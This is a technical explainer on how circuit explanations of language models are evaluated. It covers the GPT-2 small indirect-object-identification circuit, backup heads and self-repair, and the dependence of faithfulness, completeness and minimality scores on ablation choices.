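# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality: how circuit explanations of language models are judged

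## The circuit in GPT-2 small and its backup heads

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Training sets the millions of numbers inside it, so even its makers cannot read off how it arrives at a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out component by component. It often explains a particular behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that is claimed to be responsible for that behaviour. Such claims are easy to get wrong, because a plausible explanation can fit a handful of components even if the model does not work that way, so researchers want tests that could show a proposed circuit to be wrong.

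In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three such tests and tried them on their own circuit, which consists of 26 components of OpenAI's GPT-2 small. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well on its own as the whole model does. It is complete if the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both, and minimal if every part of the circuit makes a difference in at least one case.

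### The task and the model

The indirect object identification (IOI) task is to supply the last word of a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The task can be solved by collecting the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with the two names in either order, and filled them with common first names, places and objects.

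GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it keeps a long vector called the residual stream. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, a small network that works on each position separately. Every head and MLP reads the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream. Only attention heads move information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position (how strongly it "attends" there) and writes a transformed copy of the information from those positions into the current one.

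At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so each component makes its own direct contribution to the logits, apart from a final rescaling.

The main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. The model gives the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

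### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, which runs the model on an IOI sentence but gives one connection the value it would have had on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls sharply, that connection matters. In forward order, the circuit starts at the second "John".

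At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads produce the same result in two steps. First, a previous token head records at "went" that the preceding token was "John". Then the induction heads, at the second "John", attend to "went" because of that record. S-inhibition heads move the information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads copy the names they attend to into the output, so they mostly copy "Mary".

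| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Pass on the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Same, by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
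| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | Take over when the name movers fail |

(The label 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.)

The S-inhibition heads transmit mostly a position and, to a lesser extent, a name. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with their output on sentences where the repeated name or its earlier position had been changed. The resulting logit differences roughly fit the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position and name are each 1 when that signal is the original and −1 when it is reversed. With both reversed, the logit difference favored "John" by 3.16.

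The evidence for the early heads is weaker. The team left out some planned checks of the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have rather diffuse attention patterns.

The negative name movers attend to the correct name but, unlike the rest of the circuit, lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedging protects the model from very confident mistakes.

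The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the team left the MLP layers intact in every test of it. Ablating the first MLP (replacing its output so that it no longer carries information about the input) reverses the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other MLP by itself does little, but ablating all of those after the first brings the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore explain how information travels between positions when the MLPs are working, but they leave much of how the model does the task unexplained.

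### Running a circuit alone

Measuring what a circuit can do requires switching off everything else. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation, one of several methods. They built a second set of prompts from the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". For every head outside the circuit, at each token position, they replaced the output with its average over these prompts. They averaged only over prompts of the same template, because in another template the same position might hold a verb instead of a name.

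This removes the information that varies among the three-name prompts, especially the identity of the names. It also removes the information that a name occurs twice, since no name does in these prompts. It keeps what is constant across them, such as the grammatical role of the position or the fact that a head is outputting some name.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation, the simpler method of setting outputs to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of built-in constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in practice. In an early version of the work, they replaced outputs with their average over IOI prompts. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads then had little effect, because the average still carried the information that a name was repeated, though not which one.

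With this in place the score is easy to define. Write C(X) for the logits on prompt X when only circuit C is left intact, and f(C(X); X) for the logit difference that they give. Then

F(C) = E[ f(C(X); X) ],

the average over IOI prompts X. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56, and the 26-head circuit reaches 87% of that under this particular ablation.

### The heads that step in

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for name movers they had missed. Most classes in the circuit contain several heads that do nearly the same job, so the researchers ablated all three known name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in the late layers, most of which had contributed little before the ablation, were now writing the correct name to the output.

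The team classed eight heads as backup name movers because they belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. They call this cut-off arbitrary but add that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. Only four of these heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers in how they attend and write. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 favours "John", while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it. The two negative name movers also contributed to the compensation, since both weakened after the ablation and 10.7 began to promote the correct name.

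Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, again measured how the backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. In their set-up, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also fixed the backups' outputs at their values in the intact model, so that the backups could not respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is fairly direct evidence that the backups do much of the compensating.

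They also ranked possible backups in a less arbitrary way. They measured the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. This ranking recovers the original eight with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that uses only the intact model scores 0.67. The top eight in the new ranking differ slightly from the original eight, and freezing them does more damage (0.90 against 0.57), so the 2% cut-off probably missed heads that matter.

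A circuit without any backup heads can score well when run alone, so Wang and colleagues wanted a second criterion.

### Why later heads compensate

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads were caused by dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal values at each training step. A model that must predict well with parts missing might learn backups for them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, at a rate of 0.1 according to Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*. Nanda listed the dropout explanation among the open questions in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a discussion with three of the paper's authors.

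Within a year there was strong evidence against dropout as a general explanation for backup behavior. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one attention layer at a time while the model completed factual statements, and found that a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

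McGrath and colleagues wrote that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It does show that self-repair, as the phenomenon is now known, can arise without dropout, but not whether dropout gave GPT-2 small more or stronger backups than it would otherwise have had. The evidence on that question is indirect. Liu and colleagues trained models with and without dropout and found those without it easier to edit by one of two methods. They suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, but they did not look at backup heads. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, without any ablation. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern, and the researchers tentatively attribute its absence to dropout. This phenomenon is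 different from self-repair, and if anything it links dropout to less correction between layers. None of these studies compares the backup heads of two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which would test the question directly.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) helps explain how the repair works by examining the negative head 10.7 on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit, which helps stop the model from finishing "All's fair in love and" with "love". In the IOI task, "Mary" is such a word. Removing the name movers leaves much less of a prediction to suppress, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary" by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads.

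The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, and more when the copying stops. The cause of this change is still unclear, since deleting the part of the name movers' output that directly encodes the predicted name barely changed most of the backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, widened the search to single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many late heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

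Some of this compensation is close to an artefact of LayerNorm, the step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the division scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling fixed, the IOI backups kept about 80% of their growth, so they are not a by-product of the rescaling.

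Rushing and Nanda also doubt that "backup" is the right word. On general text, these heads move names even when the model is intact. In the IOI task, they also start moving names when given the residual stream that the name movers read. This fits a picture in which each layer adds whatever is still missing from a partial answer in the residual stream, so a later head has nothing to add if an earlier one has done the job. They offer this as speculation, and note that the model does not seem to compensate at all for the loss of induction and previous token heads.

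GPT-2 small may also be an unusually bad case. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran the IOI task on six Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues describe as trained without dropout. They removed heads that copy the answer until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the whole loss and ended slightly above its original logit difference. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 reached the output. One reason is that the small model's suppressing heads normally hold the answer back by 1.1 logits, against 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover more when those heads suppress less. The large model still has working backups, since preventing selected heads from responding, after somewhat heavier damage, raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But its response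 is spread over many more heads, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that some of the heads' changes cancel out, though they have not tested this.

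## Faithfulness and its dependence on the ablation

A circuit C is faithful if its average logit difference, F(C), is close to the whole model's, F(M), so that the gap |F(M) − F(C)| is small. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 for their circuit of 26 heads. This is 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They don't specify how small the gap must be for a circuit to count as faithful. Because the gap is an absolute value, a circuit that exceeds the model's logit difference by 0.46 is as unfaithful as one that falls short by the same amount.

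The 87% depends both on the 26 heads and on how the team switched off the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with seemingly minor changes and often got very different scores.

### Six choices behind the score

Anyone who tests a circuit by ablation has to settle six things, according to Miller and colleagues.

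| Choice | Main options | Test behind the 87% |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | Heads |
| Component type | Node, edge or branch | Node |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, or the value on another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or all except those the circuit specifies | All except those specified |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy |
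| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge changes it for only one of them. Ablating a branch, which is a complete path from input to output, is the most precise, but it is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

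The strictness of a faithfulness test depends on both the direction of the intervention and the set of components it changes. Wang's team ran normal prompts and ablated everything outside the circuit to see whether the model still performed well. A tester could instead run a corrupted prompt, such as one with three unrelated names, and restore only the circuit's components to their normal values to see whether performance recovers. This second test is looser because the restored signal can also travel through connections outside the circuit.

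Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### Retests of the IOI circuit

The original paper specifies particular connections between heads, but its faithfulness test ablated nodes, so connections outside the specified set stayed active. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit and kept the specified token positions, the median score rose well above 100%. This result is awkward because that variant most closely matches the original paper's claim. A circuit that scores above 100% separates the two names better than the full model does. Either it leaves out connections that normally reduce this separation, or the ablation itself increases it.

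Testing edges can also lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits that five Pythia models use to copy a repeated sequence. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The faithfulness score also depends on the replacement value. The IOI circuit scored lower with resample ablation, which takes each value from a single three-name prompt, than with mean ablation, although the drop was statistically significant only for nodes. With mean ablation, the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average (Wang's team used about seven per template). These two results probably have the same cause, since an average over one prompt is a resample, and an average over a few still carries traces of the names in those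 prompts.

A circuit that Pythia 2.8B uses to recall an athlete's sport shows how much measured faithfulness can depend on the choice of ablation. Mean-ablating the whole model reduced its accuracy to about 33%, which is chance with three possible sports. Resampling activations from an athlete in a different sport gave 0% accuracy for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because the replacement activations carry a wrong answer instead of no answer. This does not refute the original research, which was meant to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

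In the IOI task, ablating at all token positions lowered the score. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that begin "When John and Mary" (called BABA, after the order of the names) than on those that begin "When Mary and John" (ABBA), with John as the giver in both.

### From averages to single prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then compared the two averages. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a substantially higher score.

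Suppose, for example, that the model scores 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The model's average is 2.25 and the circuit's is 2, so the ratio of means is 89%. The separate ratios are 75% and 200%, and their mean is 137.5%. The second prompt dominates this mean because the model's score on it is small, and the ratio grows without limit as that score approaches zero. The ratio of means avoids this problem, but it hides that the circuit scores below the model on the first prompt and above it on the second.

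The real prompts show a similar pattern. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores could span as much as 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Tiny denominators presumably explain those extremes, but they explain the spread in the middle less easily. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so part of its good score comes from errors that cancel out.

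To find the worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit under resample ablation on all million pairs. They tested three circuits this way: IOI; "docstring", which names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation; and "greater-than", which completes a span of years with a later year. They measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions, which is 0 when the two give every word in the vocabulary the same probability. They then repeated the test with matched pairs, which for IOI share the same place and object.

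| Circuit | Mean, any pairs | Maximum, any pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the free pairing on the grounds that the explanation of IOI nowhere depends on the place or the object. That is fair, but their measure covers the whole vocabulary, while the original claim concerns only the choice between two names. In the worst free pair, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them", which leaves open whether the circuit still preferred Tiffany to Sean.

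The failures on matched pairs are harder to excuse. In one, Stephen and Jacob enjoy themselves at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The circuit predicted Jacob as the recipient with high confidence. The corrupted sentence also happened to contain the name Jacob, so the ablation may have introduced the wrong answer. Two more of the five worst matched pairs listed have the same kind of overlap, but the remaining two do not.

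Failures this bad are rare, and 99% of the matched pairs have a divergence below 2.49. But the failures are not entirely random. In the free pairing, the circuit did especially poorly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers speculate that components outside the circuit become active when the gift is romantic, but they did not trace any such components, and their prompts used only eight objects.

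### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

GPT-2 small has no known correct circuit to check against, so Miller and colleagues used X-Proportion, a tiny transformer that was not trained but compiled from a written program by a tool called Tracr. It reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

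One edge runs from the input directly to the attention head in the second layer. The model uses this edge only for the position of each token. Resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another sequence, but the positional information is the same in every sequence. The head therefore receives the same positional information as before, the output does not change, and the edge is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positional information, so the edge has to be included.

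This dependence on the ablation had already misled one evaluation. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic circuit-finding methods, all of which use or approximate resampling, against a reference circuit that was correct for zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the reference circuit for resampling. All three recovered it perfectly.

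They conclude that defining a task requires specifying the ablation as well as the prompts. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. With mean ablation, the circuit can leave that out and only has to choose the right name. They recommend deciding which of these tasks the circuit is supposed to explain, choosing the ablation that matches, and describing the procedure precisely.

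The argument is convincing for replacement values, because these determine what information the circuit receives without having to compute it. It explains less of the other variation. The number of prompts in an average and the order of averaging are not part of anyone's idea of the task. For edges and token positions, Miller's team say that the right choice is to test a circuit at the level at which it was specified. By that rule, the right test of the IOI circuit is the one in which it overshoots.

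No single replacement value always gives the hardest test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get by patching in values from another prompt than by mean ablation, the reverse of the IOI result, but that the circuits found by patching were unsatisfying. Patching was probably easier because a closely matched prompt leaves most of the original information in place. The large gap between matched and free pairs in the worst-case tests is consistent with this explanation.

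A researcher who states the ablation method can still choose the most flattering one after seeing the results. Repeating the experiment under several ablations is a better safeguard, and some recent work does this. Gong and colleagues recomputed their ranking of backup heads under zero, mean, resample and random-noise replacement, and it scored between 0.94 and 0.97 each time. A ranking based on ablating each head by itself scored between 0.60 and 0.75. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes experiments that were first done with zero ablation and then repeated with mean ablation.

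### Other prompt formats

Sometimes the ablation itself contributes to a circuit's score. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the usual sentence. Both names then occurred twice, so a rule that discards repeated names would leave neither to output. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12, but the circuit's was 2.72, or 129% of the model's. With a third "Mary", the model's fell to 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17, or 259% of the model's.

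The circuit outperforms the model here because of the test procedure. In the circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads are active only at the second "John". The test ablates them everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The S-inhibition heads then receive a signal only about "John", which steers the name movers to the right answer. In the intact model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. This shows that a circuit can outperform the model for reasons unrelated to how the model works, though it cannot explain the overshoot in the edge test, because ordinary IOI prompts repeat only one name.

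Even ordinary IOI prompts may not all share one mechanism. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt from the signals that determine where each head attends. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. Name mover 9.9 appears in both groups but responds to different signals in each. When the giver comes first, four heads mark the other name as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 responds to that mark. When the giver comes second, 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the team calls them suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits group by the wording of the prompt instead. The split in GPT-2 small might explain why the 26-head circuit scores differently on the two name orders, but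 neither team tested this.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked more broadly whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They used four tasks and three models. Their IOI variants added a third person, used passive sentences or replaced names with letters.

| Result | All tasks (136 pairs) | IOI (21 pairs) |
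|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 3 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 14 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 4 |

An imported circuit counted as a failure whenever it scored worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. Some failures may therefore be small, but others are large. In a task about which object is in which box, a circuit found on questions about the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last.

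Testing a circuit on the original prompts would not reveal that it mixes several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B by combining addition problems and box questions in one dataset. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for circuits found on each task separately. Those separate circuits did poorly on each other's tasks, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes one mechanism.

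Circuits that look different can also do the same thing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the copied tokens were, their search returned circuits with different connections. But the connections found for only one frequency band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is therefore more informative than counting shared connections.

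### Scoring many circuit sizes

Automatic methods usually rank a model's edges by importance and let the user decide how many to keep, which adds circuit size to the list of choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, deal with this by scoring a method over many sizes. At ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, the method supplies a circuit C_k, where k is the share of edges it may keep. Its faithfulness is

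f(C_k) = (m(C_k) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the logit difference between the correct answer to the prompt and the correct answer to a paired counterfactual prompt, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Two areas then summarise the curve:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1.

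A method gets a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) by finding components that help with the task. It gets a good CMD (circuit-model distance), where 0 is best, by matching the model, including the components that hurt performance. A circuit without the negative name movers, for example, may exceed the model's score, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. Mueller and colleagues separate the two metrics because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both.

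The benchmark fixes the counterfactual for every prompt, which makes methods comparable, but the results still depend on the ablation. One search method, a fast estimate of each edge's effect, had a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small's IOI task when it searched with the benchmark's counterfactuals and 0.29 when it searched with mean ablation. The team expected this because searching with the benchmark's counterfactuals more closely resembles the test.

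Other researchers have also used these measures. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition scored by the area under the faithfulness curve, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses CMD to compare search methods on Llama 3.1.

Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with more than half of the model's edges make up half of the range, while those with fewer than 1% make up only a hundredth. A method that recovered nothing until the circuit included the whole model would get a CMD of about 0.75, which is what random circuits in GPT-2 small score. A method can therefore improve its score a lot without getting better at finding circuits small enough for a person to study.

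## Completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the model's score and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model M that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running in parallel. The model gets the answer right if either circuit works (an OR operation). Suppose the logit difference F is 3 when at least one works and 0 when neither does. Then F(M) and F(C₁) are both 3, so C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, although the model uses C₂ just as much.

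The omission shows up when C₁ is taken away from both sides. Nothing remains of the circuit, which now scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. Completeness generalises this comparison. A circuit C is complete if

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C,

where C \ K means C without the parts in K. The expression on the left is the incompleteness score. For C₁ it reaches 3 when K is C₁ itself. A circuit that contains both C₁ and C₂ scores 0 for every K.

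### The search for a bad subset

The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. Wang and colleagues judged testing them all intractable and sampled K in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, removed each class of heads as a whole, and ran a greedy search for the most harmful sets. At each step, the search draws ten of the remaining heads at random and adds the one with the largest effect to K. They ran the search ten times and kept the five worst sets.

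The random subsets and the whole classes gave only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but it measures something different.) Completeness requires a small gap for every subset, so a single subset with a large gap is enough for the circuit to fail.

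It is hard to tell from the failure what the circuit is missing, because the sets mix heads from several classes. One set, for example, contains negative name mover 10.7, induction head 5.5 and both previous token heads. Wang and colleagues could not interpret these sets and left them to future work.

The paper also describes the search inconsistently. In the main text, each step maximises the incompleteness score, but the pseudocode in the appendix picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, without comparing it to the model's. If the team ran the pseudocode as printed, a search that maximised the incompleteness score might have found even worse sets. Either way, 3.09 is a lower bound on the worst case.

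Some later studies have used an easier version of the test. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how fine-tuning changes the IOI circuit, states the definition for every subset K but tests only subsets that are whole classes of heads. The original circuit also passed this easier version.

### Minimality

Adding every component of the model to the circuit would make it complete, so Wang and colleagues also wanted a test for unnecessary parts. The obvious test is to remove one node and see whether the score changes. It fails on the OR model, where removing a node from C₁ changes nothing as long as C₂ is working. The definition therefore allows other parts to be removed first. A circuit C is minimal if for every node v in C there is some subset K of the other nodes for which

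|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

In the OR model, suppose v is in C₁ and K is C₂. Once C₂ is removed, the circuit scores 3 with v and 0 without it, so v is needed.

For most heads in the IOI circuit, the team took K to be the other heads in its class. An appendix lists the K used for each head and the two resulting scores. Four of its rows appear here, with the change between the two scores also given as a share of the model's score of 3.56.

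| Head v | Removed beforehand (K) | Score with v | Score without v | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.10 (S-inhibition) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | −0.77 (22%) |
| 9.0 (backup) | Other name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | −0.04 (1%) |
| 9.6 (name mover) | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | +0.20 (6%) |
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 | +0.94 (26%) |

Head 8.10 clearly matters, because the circuit scores 1.01 when it is the only S-inhibition head left and almost nothing when it is removed too. Head 9.0 barely passes the minimality test. Restoring it adds only 0.04, even when nearly every other head that could write a name has been removed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little, but they count any effect of at least 1% as nontrivial.

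Because the score is an absolute value, a head also passes if the circuit does better without it. That makes sense for 10.7, a negative head, but less for 9.6, whose stated role is to copy the correct name. Once 9.9 and 10.0 are removed, the circuit does better without 9.6. The backup and negative heads may be overcompensating for its loss, but whatever the cause, this row is not evidence that 9.6 copies the correct name.

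A backup head's measured contribution also depends on when it is removed. The circuit scores 2.11 with all three name movers removed. The team then removed six of the backups one at a time, and the score fell to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. The largest drop, 0.42, came from removing head 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model. If the team had removed it first, the drop might have been quite different.

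The table gives 9.9 a starting score of 2.62, which does not match the rest of the paper. No other head is removed before 9.9, so this score should be F(C), the score of the full circuit, and the faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies that F(C) is 3.10. The paper does not explain the difference. The two figures may come from different samples of prompts or different stages of the work. The comparison between heads probably still holds, but the percentages are rough.

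The minimality test is much easier to pass than the completeness test. Completeness must hold for every K, whereas minimality requires only one suitable K for each node, which the researcher may search for. For head 5.8, the team used the two negative name movers instead of the other induction heads. An incomplete search can therefore make a circuit look more complete or less minimal than it is. A stricter, statistical test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) rejects the IOI circuit as non-minimal, because removing a few of its edges has little effect.

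### A circuit half the size

To test whether the criteria could distinguish a good circuit from a worse one, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without any backup or negative heads. It has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, both previous token heads, and two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes.

The naive circuit's faithfulness gap is only 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit. Faithfulness alone would favour the naive circuit, even though it leaves out everything the team had learned about backups. The easier completeness tests favour the full circuit. When the team removed random sets of heads or whole classes from both the model and the naive circuit, the model scored much higher. This is to be expected when the name movers are removed, because the model still has backup heads that copy names and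 the naive circuit has none.

Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so the hardest version of the test could not distinguish a circuit that includes the backups from one that lacks them. Both circuits may be badly incomplete, or removing an odd mixture of heads may put the network in a state so unusual that no small circuit would behave the same way. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct, and the practical evidence for the full circuit's completeness comes from the easier tests.

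### Counterexamples to the definitions

Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin, in a LessWrong post from a research programme held in the winter of 2023–24, argued that the formulas do not capture the ideas behind them. Their simplest point is that completeness includes faithfulness. If K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, so every unfaithful circuit is also incomplete. A bad completeness score could therefore mean that the circuit lacks backups or just that it performs badly.

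The main example is a model with three nodes whose outputs are added together. Node A does the task by itself. The other two always output +1 and −1, which cancel. If zero ablation removes only one of them, the sum is wrong and the task fails.

| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

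The circuit {A, −1} is incomplete, and removing −1 makes it complete, even though completeness is supposed to mean that nothing is missing. The circuit also counts as minimal, because removing −1 repairs it and so changes the score a great deal. The same flaw in the minimality test lets 9.6 pass.

The full set {A, +1, −1} satisfies all three criteria, and so does {A}, which is a third of its size. The minimality criterion doesn't detect the unnecessary nodes because it tests one node at a time, and neither +1 nor −1 can be removed without the other. If a researcher had drawn the two as a single node, the larger circuit would have failed. The result therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin conclude that the test should cover groups of nodes as well as single ones.

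Mean ablation would avoid the problem in this example, because replacing a constant with its average changes nothing. But the problem would return if a pair of nodes wrote x and −x, with x varying from prompt to prompt. Real components in GPT-2 small do partly cancel, as the name movers and negative heads show. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that cancellation can also inflate faithfulness. In a large network, a search can choose which nodes to ablate so that their effects cancel and almost any small circuit appears to work. The commenter recommends ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would break a cancellation that depends on removing them all at once.

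### Whether idle backups belong in the explanation

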